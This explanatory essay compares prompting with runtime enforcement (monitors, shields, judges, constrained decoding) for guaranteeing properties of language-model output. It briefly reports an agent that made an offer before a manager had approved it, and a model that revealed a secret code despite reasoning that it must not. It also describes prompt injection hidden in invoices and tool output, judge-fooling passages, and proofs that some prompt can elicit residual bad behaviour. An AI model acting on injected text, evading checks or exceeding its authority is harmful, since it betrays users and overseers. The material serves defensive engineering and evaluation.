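# Prompting versus runtime shielding as ways to guarantee properties of model output

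## What it means to guarantee a property of a model's output

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers use these models to build products such as chat assistants, coding tools, and agents that send messages or move money for people. Most of these products work only if the output meets some condition. For example, it may have to be valid JSON (a text format that other software can read), stay within a spending limit, or leave out a customer's medical history.

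A developer can write the condition into the prompt, the text the model receives, and rely on the model to comply. Alternatively, the developer can use runtime enforcement, which is any mechanism outside the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) that restricts or blocks output while the system runs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and error, call one such mechanism a shield. Prompting and enforcement can both be good enough for a given job, but they support very different claims, and using the word "guarantee" for both tends to obscure the difference.

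### From prompt to action

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a framework for constraining model output, gives the usual formal description of how they generate text. A model is a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token. This picking step is called decoding. It can be greedy, always taking the most probable token, or random, picking more probable tokens more often.

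One toy example is a prompt that asks for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The answer 5+7 complies, but the model could also return 2+2, 1+1+1 or "banana". The prompt makes compliant answers more likely but doesn't rule out the others. Because decoding is usually random, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as a basic obstacle to relying on agents. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the most probable continuation may still be wrong.

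OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) describes a chat conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as developer, user, assistant or tool. The system prompt is the message that holds the developer's standing instructions, and it normally comes before anything the user types. Training teaches the model to treat the roles differently, but they are still only part of the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data: "there is only ever 'next token'". A system prompt and a pasted web page both reach the model as tokens, and both affect what comes next.

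To let a model use tools, the developer describes each available operation to it, and the model can then write a structured request to use one. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Application code runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, where it becomes input for the next round. The developer can insert a check between the request and its execution, but only when the tool runs in the developer's application. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* calls these client tools and distinguishes them from server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines.

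Mistakes also do more harm once a model can use tools. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, describes an agent that offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one run, the agent then tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already arrived. Tool results also bring in text written by strangers. Some of it may contain prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that the model may follow as if its user or operator had given them. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

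### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user. A slightly altered version of it is useful for comparing mechanisms. Suppose the developer wants three rules to hold:

- **Rule A:** every tool call is valid JSON for its schema, the formal description of the fields a tool accepts and the type of each.
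- **Rule B:** payments to one recipient never exceed 500 a day.
- **Rule C:** no personal data goes to outsiders.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice and email the plumber a confirmation. The application assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the request and the text of the invoice. The model generates a payment call token by token. Application code receives the finished call, runs it and returns the bank's response to the model, which then writes the email. A developer could intervene at several points in this process.

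| Point in the pipeline | Mechanism | Information available | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Instruction in the system prompt | Whatever the developer can put into words | A, B and C, as requests |
| At each token | Constrained decoding, which removes tokens that would break a formal constraint | The text so far and the schema | A |
| Between a finished call and its execution | Action monitor, a rule-based program that allows, blocks or replaces each action; or a shield | The call, earlier calls, a clock, a list of insiders | B, and the question of who counts as an outsider in C |
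| Between a finished email and its sending | Judge, a classifier or language model that scores text for violations | The wording of the email | The question of what counts as personal data in C |

A shield can also act earlier than the table shows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one version that gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses and another that corrects its choice afterwards.

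### Properties as sets

An output property is a condition that an output either meets or violates, so it amounts to a set of permitted outputs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of permissible strings drawn from all the strings that the tokens can form. For an agent, the set contains traces, which are the sequences of tokens or actions produced so far. Rule B has to be checked against traces because a single payment of 200 is within the cap, but three such payments to the same plumber on the same day exceed it.

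Before any mechanism can enforce a rule, someone has to define which outputs satisfy it. The schema does this completely for rule A. For rule C, the developer must still decide whether a first name counts as personal data and whether the company's outside accountant is an outsider, so two developers could word the rule identically and mean different sets of outputs.

A syntactic property depends only on the form of the text. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of containing no slur from a fixed list. A semantic property depends on what the text means, whether it is true, or what it causes. Their example is giving no instructions for illegal activities. Text can have a syntactic property but lack a semantic one. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) shows that a well-formed robot plan can still tell the robot to put down an object it has not picked up. Similarly, a payment call can satisfy rule A and still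 send the plumber's money to a stranger.

The daily cap falls somewhere between form and meaning. You can't tell from a single call whether it breaks rule B, but a short program with a running total and a reliable clock can always determine this. No such program exists for rule C, because a pattern can find a sixteen-digit card number but will miss a sentence about the neighbour in flat four and her operation. Ray makes the same distinction in the original example, where an exact check can handle the payment cap but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information.

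Another distinction is between safety and liveness properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. With a safety property, every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into the set, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the run in the set, so it is never too late to satisfy the property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a fully correct program must never finish with a wrong answer, which is safety, and it must finish, which is liveness.

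All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. Ray uses a requirement that is not a safety property, "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", to show what blocking cannot do. When the model proposes the payment, a gate cannot determine whether the confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, nothing can reverse it, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped a compliant run. A one-hour deadline would make the violation visible, but a mechanism that can only block still cannot make the assistant write the confirmation.

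An assistant that does nothing obeys rules A, B and C, so it is also necessary to measure whether permitted outputs get through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or blocking nothing. Achieving both is harder, and they prove that for some properties of meaning no algorithm can do it if the model can produce every possible string.

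An imperfect check can be measured by its miss rate, the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate, the share of compliant outputs it stops. Developers can often make a check sound by accepting more false blocks. For example, a check that blocks all email to outsiders is sound for rule C and needs only a list of addresses, but it also stops the plumber's confirmation.

### Four grades of assurance

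The claim that a system "never" breaks a rule can rest on four quite different kinds of support.

**A measured success rate** is the share of test runs that complied. It describes only those tests, and applying it to other runs is extrapolation. Barres and colleagues ran 20 configurations of eleven recent models on 100 workplace tasks. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, completed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were difficult for technical reasons, but 61.3% of those that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. A developer who quoted one overall rate for the email assistant would hide the same kind of gap between rule A and rule C.

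**A statistical bound** uses a mathematical argument to extend test results to untested cases, under stated assumptions. Ray's version runs a judge over a calibration set of known violations, then sets the blocking threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen target. The main assumption is that later violations could be swapped with the calibration examples without changing the statistics. The bound also applies only to the average over many possible calibrations and deployments, so the miss rate of any particular system could exceed the target.

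Such a bound can be true but useless. When Ray set a 5% target, the procedure's threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges. This was partly because the test set was small. It had only 35 violations, half of them available for calibration at a time, and a 5% guarantee of this type needs at least 19 such examples to allow any threshold other than blocking everything.

**A proof relative to a model of the environment** shows that no violation can occur as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. Shields provide this kind of guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs from a safety rule and an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that has to cover everything the real environment might do. For example, the developer of the email assistant might prove that the payment cap holds in a model where each approved transfer happens once. If the bank sometimes retries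 a slow transfer and charges twice, the plumber can receive 800 despite the cap, even though the proof is valid.

**A proof for every input** assumes only that the mechanism is correctly implemented. Constrained decoding provides such a proof for the form of the output. Nagy and colleagues state that any output the algorithm returns satisfies the constraint by construction, whatever the prompt. Ray proves a similar result for gates that check actions. If a program can recognise, step by step, when a trace has violated the property, a gate built on that program is sound for every possible stream of proposed actions. Amer and colleagues add that, in practice, the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one.

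The grade applies to a specific claim, and a small change in wording can lower it. "The monitor never approves more than 500 a day to one account number" can be proved for every input. "No supplier receives more than 500 a day" also depends on the assumption that each supplier has only one account, which may be false. Amer and colleagues therefore ask anyone who offers an assurance to name the exact policy, the outputs or actions it covers and the assumptions about observation, and to distinguish proved properties from measured reliability.

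### The arithmetic of repeated use

A failure rate that looks low in testing can still make failures likely in deployment, because products run many times. If each use fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, that probability is about 10% over 100 uses, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000.

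The same formula applies within one long task, where Ray uses it for a judge that screens H actions in a row. If the judge misses 1% of violations and all 50 actions in an episode are violations, the probability that at least one gets through is 39%. If only one action in ten is a violation, that probability drops to about 5%.

Passing every test is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If n independent trials produce no failures, the largest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is very nearly 3/n for large n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be one in a thousand, or an average of 1,000 failures per million uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure per million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

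Both calculations assume independence, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* had a 68.2% success rate. If that rate applied equally and independently to every task, the agent would succeed in all three runs on about 32% of tasks and in at least one run on about 97%. The measured figures were 50.0% and 84.0%. Failures cluster on particular tasks, so the agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others.

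*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found the same pattern over 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 58.31%. If attempts were independent, 20 successes in a row would be almost impossible at that rate, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all 20 was 46.89%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% on every attempt. The average is the right number for a large stream of fresh, varied requests, but it can badly overstate or understate the success rate of a payment routine that a firm runs every morning.

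In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own failure probability p_i. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms. They estimate these probabilities for a test set, by repeated sampling or from the model's token probabilities, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to the even riskier ones expected in a larger deployment. When they forecast misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for planning and much better than assuming that a clean test means zero risk, but they have a wide margin of error and require test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution.

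### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The failure rate p is an average over some mix of inputs, so it doesn't apply to an attacker, who has no reason to draw from that mix. If one input in a million always makes the assistant leak a customer's address and all the others are harmless, ordinary use has a failure rate of one in a million, but an attacker who finds the bad input can cause a leak every time. Even an input that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

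Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on expected loss. If a share α of uses is hostile, an attacker succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, no matter how small the average error is in ordinary traffic. With one hostile use in 10,000, a 50% success rate and a loss of 10,000 per leak, the expected loss is at least 0.50 per use.

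Statistical bounds weaken in the same way, because their assumption about resemblance fails. Ray added one fixed 16-token passage to the text that judges read, without changing the request under judgment. For eight of eleven judges, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. In Ray's corrected bound, a guaranteed risk of δ for a whole episode grows to as much as δ + Hη, where H is the number of actions and η is the most that such tampering can add to the miss rate. If δ and η are both 5% and the episode has 20 actions, the sum is 105%, so the bound guarantees nothing. A developer can compensate by calibrating more strictly, but only with a verified upper limit on η. Ray's experiment doesn't provide one, because a successful attack gives only a lower limit on η.

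A proof for every input does not have this weakness, because it doesn't rely on an average. The monitor refuses the third payment of 200 whether the request came from the user or from a sentence hidden in the invoice. A proof relative to a model covers only the hostile behavior that the model allows the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game in which the environment is the opponent and may make any move the abstraction permits, so the proof covers attacks made up of permitted moves but not attacks that use a move missing from the abstraction.

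## Rules stated in the prompt

The simplest way to ask for an output property is to state it in the prompt. The developer of the email assistant can add "never pay one recipient more than 500 a day" to the system prompt in under a minute, and the assistant will usually keep to the cap. But the rule is just part of the model's input, so it can only change the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

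### What an instruction changes

An instruction in the prompt can make violations less likely, but it can't rule them out. At each step, a model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Token i gets exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random the higher it is. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. So does every sequence of tokens, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An instruction changes the scores, which may cut the total probability of violating outputs from 90% to 0.1%, but not to zero.

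McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how much stating one very simple rule changed an agent's behaviour. Coding agents read a configuration file at the start of each session, and McMillan's file told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every new or modified function with a fixed comment. None of 524 functions carried the comment without the file, compared with 67.7% of 529 with it. The one-sentence instruction had a large effect, but the agent still left out the comment about a third of the time, even though the rule was unambiguous and no attacker was present.

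The remedies that developers usually try made no detectable difference to compliance. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction from top to bottom, spread the material over several files and added a second file that contradicted the rule. The task mattered far more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button component and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall within a session, and the odds of compliance dropped by about 5.6% with each additional function. That decline was uneven, and McMillan had not set out to test for it, so the finding needs replication. If it holds, developers who test a rule only on short tasks will overestimate how well it works on long ones.

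Real prompts contain many rules, often one inside another. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) has 600 prompts with constraints nested up to three levels deep. One example calls for a report with three sections, an executive summary with two subsections, and, in one of those subsections, a single sentence that mentions "YoY". Every constraint is syntactic, and a program checks each one in the part of the output it applies to. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models tested, met all the constraints on 86.7% of the prompts without nesting, 49.3% of those with one level of nesting, and 35.3% of those with three. Five of the seven models met all the constraints on 6.0% or less of the prompts with three levels.

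Part of this decline is arithmetic, since a model that meets each of ten independent constraints 95% of the time meets all ten only about 60% of the time. Nesting adds to the decline because a response that omits a section also fails every constraint inside it. The models were also poor at counting. Across all seven, responses that had to contain an exact number of characters did so only 53.5% of the time. An exact character count is a good example of a requirement that models often miss when prompted for it, even though a short program can check it perfectly.

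### Temperature zero and truncated sampling

One objection to the softmax argument is that some decoding settings do give tokens a probability of zero. Temperature zero means greedy decoding, which gives every token except the most probable one a probability of zero. Truncated sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, either a fixed number or enough to reach a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. With these settings, many violating outputs are impossible for a given input.

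At temperature zero, the model is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. If the assistant handles an invoice correctly once, it will do so again as long as the model, the software and the text stay exactly the same. That result does not prove that it will handle a different invoice correctly. Truncation removes improbable tokens, but a forbidden token can be the most probable one. If an invoice makes a forbidden payment of 600 the most likely continuation, the model will produce that payment every time at temperature zero.

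Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will follow the rules in its prompt. Mao and Chen ran five of their seven models at temperature zero, and the best of the five met all the constraints on only 33.2% of prompts. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) cites a finding by Liu and Meng that rewording a request without changing its content can make a model break the required format even at temperature zero. Developers are also losing the option to set the temperature. In Verma's own tests, the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected any temperature setting.

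### Schemas in the prompt, with validation and retries

Verma mainly studies the prompted version of rule A. Many developers put a schema in the prompt and try again if the response fails a check by Pydantic, a Python library that tests data against declared types and limits. In August 2026, Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step task: identify the entities in a question, gather facts about them, and answer. Each step had its own schema, and a failed response went back to the model with the error message, up to three times.

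Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. The overall rate of 28.2% is a poor guide to any one model because Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures. It failed 66.1% of its attempts, compared with 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o often returned the schema itself instead of data that fit it, while GPT-5.6 models tended to break the pattern for identifiers. One of them turned a street address into "888_7th_avenue", although identifiers had to begin with a letter.

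The most common failure, with 681 cases, was a code fence around the JSON. A code fence is a pair of marker lines that a chat window displays as a box and a strict JSON parser rejects. After Verma stripped the fences, only 48.0% of these responses passed. The rest had a second violation, nearly always a text field over its length limit. The parser had stopped at the fence, so it had not reported the second violation.

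Validating and retrying counts as runtime enforcement because the check sits outside the prompt. The loop returns an output only if the validator has passed it, so if the loop is implemented correctly, every output it returns satisfies whatever the validator tests, for any input, including hostile ones. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability q, the loop needs 1/q attempts on average, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. With four attempts, that chance is 0.01% if q is 90% and about 66% if q is 10%.

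A valid answer is not guaranteed. In Verma's study, 948 of 973 runs finished all three steps. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 that didn't, and in all 24 the same field was over its limit on every attempt, so the failures were not independent. The retry messages helped little. When the output was wrapped in a code fence, the error message covered only the parsing problem, and in 23 of the 24 cases the model received the length error just once before its attempts ran out. Verma proposes stripping the fence before composing the message, but has not tested whether models would then correct the length. The remaining run, by GPT-4o-mini, failed on a rule that the validator enforced but that was missing from the prompt.

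A validator can test conditions that a JSON schema does not express. Verma's validator checked that a stated number of facts matched the number listed. For the assistant, a validator could compare a proposed payment with the day's running total, but it could enforce rule C only as well as the developer's test for personal data allowed. Retrying also works only before the output has been acted on, so the application can reject a draft email repeatedly but cannot take back one it has sent.

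### Ranking instructions by their source

In use, a prompt contains both the developer's instructions and text from people who may want something else, so the model has to settle which instruction applies. Model developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among sources. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, credit Wallace and colleagues with formalising it in 2024. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool output. Model developers train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked source.

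This training works, though unevenly. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Mini before and after additional training on such conflicts. The model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when the user contradicted the system prompt and from 0.83 to 0.95 when the user contradicted the developer, but stayed at 0.86 when the developer contradicted the system prompt. However, a score for how much people preferred the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

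To apply the instruction hierarchy, a model must interpret what a text means in context, which limits how reliable the hierarchy can become. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, describe an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. It receives an email asking when the next model will be released, and nothing in the email's form shows whether the question conflicts with the system prompt. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the question is only something to report, but if the user has asked the assistant to answer new emails, it becomes a request that the system prompt forbids the assistant to fulfill.

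Kariyappa and Suh divide the task into three stages: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one prevails, and writing a response that carries out the decision. They read the reasoning that models produce before answering and found failures at every stage. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade revealing it, and the user asked the model to rewrite the system prompt's instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code had to stay out of the response, but then included it.

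Compliance also falls as the conversation moves further from the rule. In another of their tests, the system prompt required English and the user later asked for French. Gemma 4 31B complied with the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, and never after eight. When asked separately whether the two instructions conflicted, the same model answered correctly almost every time. It could still recognise the rule in its prompt, even though it had stopped following it.

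### How often the ranking holds

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer built the broadest of these tests. Of its 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 have a lower-ranked source contradicting a higher one, and the other 365 are controls with no conflict. Some scenarios are single exchanges, while others have the model run a simulated coding, retail or health-support system in which its tool calls have lasting effects. Programs score the results, using a language-model judge where the score depends on meaning. The judge's labels matched the human labels on all 300 responses that people also labelled.

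The team ran 32 model configurations five times each. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Compliance averaged 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when tool output contradicted the user. The averages on the controls were 96.6% and 98.3%, so most of the shortfall comes from the conflict rather than a general inability to do the task. In a sample of 10,000 successful responses to tool conflicts, 79.0% completed the user's task fully and another 16.8% did so substantially, so models did not pass mainly by refusing to work.

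| Requirement under test | Compliance when the user contradicts the system prompt (%) | Compliance when tool output contradicts the user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and structure of the response | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Limits on disclosing information | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Which tool actions are allowed | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Which arguments and targets are allowed | 91.5 | 76.7 |
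| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 | not tested |
| The user's goal and required steps | not tested | 66.6 |

Rules about the form of the output are the easiest to guarantee with enforcement, but these averages show no such advantage for prompting. When tool output interfered, models followed rules about response format least often and rules protecting information most often. When the user interfered, they followed rules about permitted topics more often than rules about format. One possible reason is that safety training already covers leaks and unauthorised actions, whereas switching to another language looks harmless. McCauley and colleagues can't rule out this overlap between safety training and the rules tested. Developers can't assume that a simple rule will hold under pressure. A ban on all tool calls, the bluntest rule in the test, held only 53.2% of the time when users asked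 for a tool call.

Stricter wording helped on average. Against users, average compliance rose from 78.3% for a plainly stated rule to 93.2% for one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The average dropped to 85.0% for a third version that prescribed the exact refusal to give. Some of that drop may come from models that kept the original rule but got the refusal wrong, since the test now required both. Against tool output, warnings raised the average from 63.4% to 69.3%, and more detailed warnings raised it to 76.2%.

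The effect of a warning varied widely between models. Without one, compliance was 31.0% for Grok 4.20 and 31.6% for Nova 2 Lite. With the detailed warning, it rose to 88.9% for Grok but only 35.2% for Nova. Average compliance also ranged from 64.0% to 75.4% depending on how the hostile text was presented. A developer who hardens a prompt therefore has to measure the result on the model in use, and again after switching models.

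Even a perfect test score doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow the rules in its prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in every category of tool conflict, in all five runs, over 1,824 scenarios. The 3/n rule would put the true failure rate below about 0.16% if those scenarios were independent draws from real use, but they are variations on 28 types of test, each with a single user request. The same model scored 93.1% when the user contradicted the system prompt, and 81.6% on tests of which tool actions were allowed.

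Other tests of Opus 4.6 show that a perfect score in one setting may not carry over to another. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card Anthropic published in February 2026, prompt injection succeeded 0% of the time in a restricted coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth, so attacks evidently kept failing against some targets and succeeded early against others.

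### Whether some prompt always works

Better training keeps lowering violation rates. However, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training can't make a violation impossible unless it removes the behaviour completely, because some prompt will bring out any behaviour that remains possible.

The proof treats the model's probability distribution over text before any prompt, P, as a mixture P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad one. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the average score under P₋ is at most some negative number γ. The crucial assumption is that, after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the two components still differ in their predictions for the next sentence by more than a fixed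 amount β. This difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Under this assumption, for any α above zero and any margin ε, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

The mechanism is Bayes' rule. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. After a prompt s, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the bad component is

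log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(s) / P₊(s)).

Each sentence typical of P₋ adds more than β to the second term on average. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. The first term is then about −13.8, so about 14 sentences make the components equally likely, and five more raise the probability of the bad one to 99%. If training made the bad component another million times rarer, an attacker would need only about 14 extra sentences.

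A system prompt does not guarantee good behaviour in this framework either. Wolf and colleagues show that an instruction placed before the attacker's text gives finite protection, which a longer attack can overcome. This result needs a further assumption that limits how much the evidence from the text can vary. They obtain similar results for attacks spread over a conversation and for systems that generate several answers and keep the best-behaved one. In experiments on the LLaMA models of the time, prompts built by the method in the proof drew out the unwanted behaviour.

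How well the theorem applies to a product depends on its assumptions. Treating the model as a mixture assumes little, since any distribution can be split in two, but requiring the two components to remain distinguishable permanently is a much stronger assumption. A model might become more cautious after a long run of hostile text, and then further sentences would stop adding evidence and the odds would level off. Chat models also receive markers showing who wrote each passage, and training could weaken the influence of a user's words on the assistant's conduct. Whether either effect exempts a particular model from the theorem is an empirical question.

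Another weakness is that the attack may need too long a prompt. If β were 0.001 in the example above, the attacker would need nearly 14,000 sentences, which is more than some models can process. The framework also assumes that each individual sentence has a true behaviour score, but nobody has such a score for a rule like "no personal data".

Truncated sampling sets some tokens' probabilities to zero, but it does so separately for each input, so it cannot guarantee that a given token will never appear. A token that falls below the cut after one prompt can be the most probable after another, and an attacker's text shifts probabilities in this way.

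The theorem therefore means that developers cannot conclude that no input can cause a behavior just because it almost never happens. The theorem does not estimate how hard it is to find a prompt that causes the behavior in a current model. It also applies only to the model, not to any monitor that checks what the model proposes.

### Injection rates of recent models

The evidence on the practical difficulty consists only of measurements, and the results have improved quickly. OpenAI's August 2026 tests of its GPT-5.6 models separate direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones hidden in material that a tool returns. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an OpenAI model trained to find them. Indirect attacks succeeded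 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The two groups used different attacks, so their rates are not cleanly comparable, but the gap is in the same direction as the one McCauley and colleagues found. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads invoices from strangers, and Sol's 3.77% is about one attempt in 27.

Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, from the same generation as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, adaptive attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Newer models, including Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), may well have lower rates.

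A rate of 0.41% is an achievement and will be good enough for many products, but it was measured only on the attacks that the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions about its own alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and this applies equally here.

### What a prompt can do that a check cannot

The great advantage of prompting, however, is that the developer does not have to define the rule. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the formatting instructions in two versions of Anthropic's chat product. Claude should use as little formatting as clarity requires, and none in friendly or emotional conversations. It should never use bullet points when it declines a task, so that the refusal seems less harsh. A program can detect bullet points but has no exact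 test for whether a message declines something or a conversation has become emotional. The two versions also differ on when to allow lists, one permitting them where they are essential to clarity and the other where they merely help. A model can act on that difference, although no grammar could express it.

The same applies to rule C, "Don't tell outsiders about a customer's health, even indirectly." This one line covers the neighbour in flat four and her operation. The model will sometimes misapply the rule, but without it, the model might not treat her operation as confidential at all.

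Prompts are also quick to change. When tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed problems in some areas of child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with them by editing its chat product's system prompt while it worked on a training fix for later models. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in that system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did with no system prompt.

Finally, an instruction can get the assistant to do something, which a mechanism that only blocks actions cannot. If the developer adds a sentence asking the assistant to confirm every payment in writing, the plumber will usually get a confirmation. The prompt also affects how useful a strict check is. If the prompt states the daily cap, the assistant can propose paying the rest of the invoice tomorrow. Otherwise, it may keep submitting the same payment, which the monitor will refuse each time.

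## Decoding restricted by a grammar or schema

Constrained decoding can provably enforce rule A for every input, because it removes tokens that would break the format before the software picks the next token. The proof covers only the form of the call, and it depends on conditions that real systems don't always meet.

### One token at a time

The developer supplies a grammar, a set of formal rules that define which strings are valid, or a JSON schema, which software translates into a grammar. Text is completable if some continuation would turn it into a valid string. Constrained decoding keeps the text completable by repeating four steps:

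1. The model assigns a probability to every token.
2. A checker finds the tokens that would leave the text completable. It permits the end token only if the text is already valid.
3. The decoder masks all other tokens, meaning that it sets their probabilities to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one.
4. The decoder picks a permitted token and adds it to the text. The parser, which tracks the text's position in the grammar, moves forward.

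Write p(v | w) for the model's probability of token v after text w, and A(w) for the set of permitted tokens. The masked probability is

q(v | w) = p(v | w) / Z(w) if v is in A(w), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(w) is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens in A(w). Z(w) has to be above zero. Softmax ensures this as long as the decoder masks before it truncates. If the decoder first kept only the ten most probable tokens, all ten might be forbidden.

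Suppose the payment schema has one field, an amount that must be a positive whole number, and the model has only eight tokens: `{"amount":`, `2`, `5`, `00`, `0}`, `}`, `Sure` and the end token.

| Text so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"amount":` |
| `{"amount":` | `2`, `5` |
| `{"amount":2` | `2`, `5`, `00`, `0}`, `}` |
| `{"amount":200` | `2`, `5`, `00`, `0}`, `}` |
| `{"amount":200}` | the end token |

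If the model gives `Sure` a probability of 70% at the start and `{"amount":` only 20%, the mask still leaves `{"amount":` as the only choice. Suppose that at the second step `2` has a probability of 45% and `5` has 15%. Their sum, Z, is 60%, so masking raises their probabilities to 75% and 25%.

### Automata and tokens that straddle symbols

The checker has to store enough about the text so far to determine what may follow. If a regular expression defines the format, a finite automaton is enough. This machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each character. In the payment example, it needs a state for each position in `{"amount":`, one for the inside of the number and one for the closed object.

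Nested formats such as JSON need more memory, because lists can contain lists to any depth and the checker has to track how many are still open. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, which gains a symbol when a bracket opens and loses one when it closes. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) illustrates this with sums in parentheses, where a closing parenthesis is permitted after "(1" but not after "1", because only "(1" leaves an open parenthesis on the stack.

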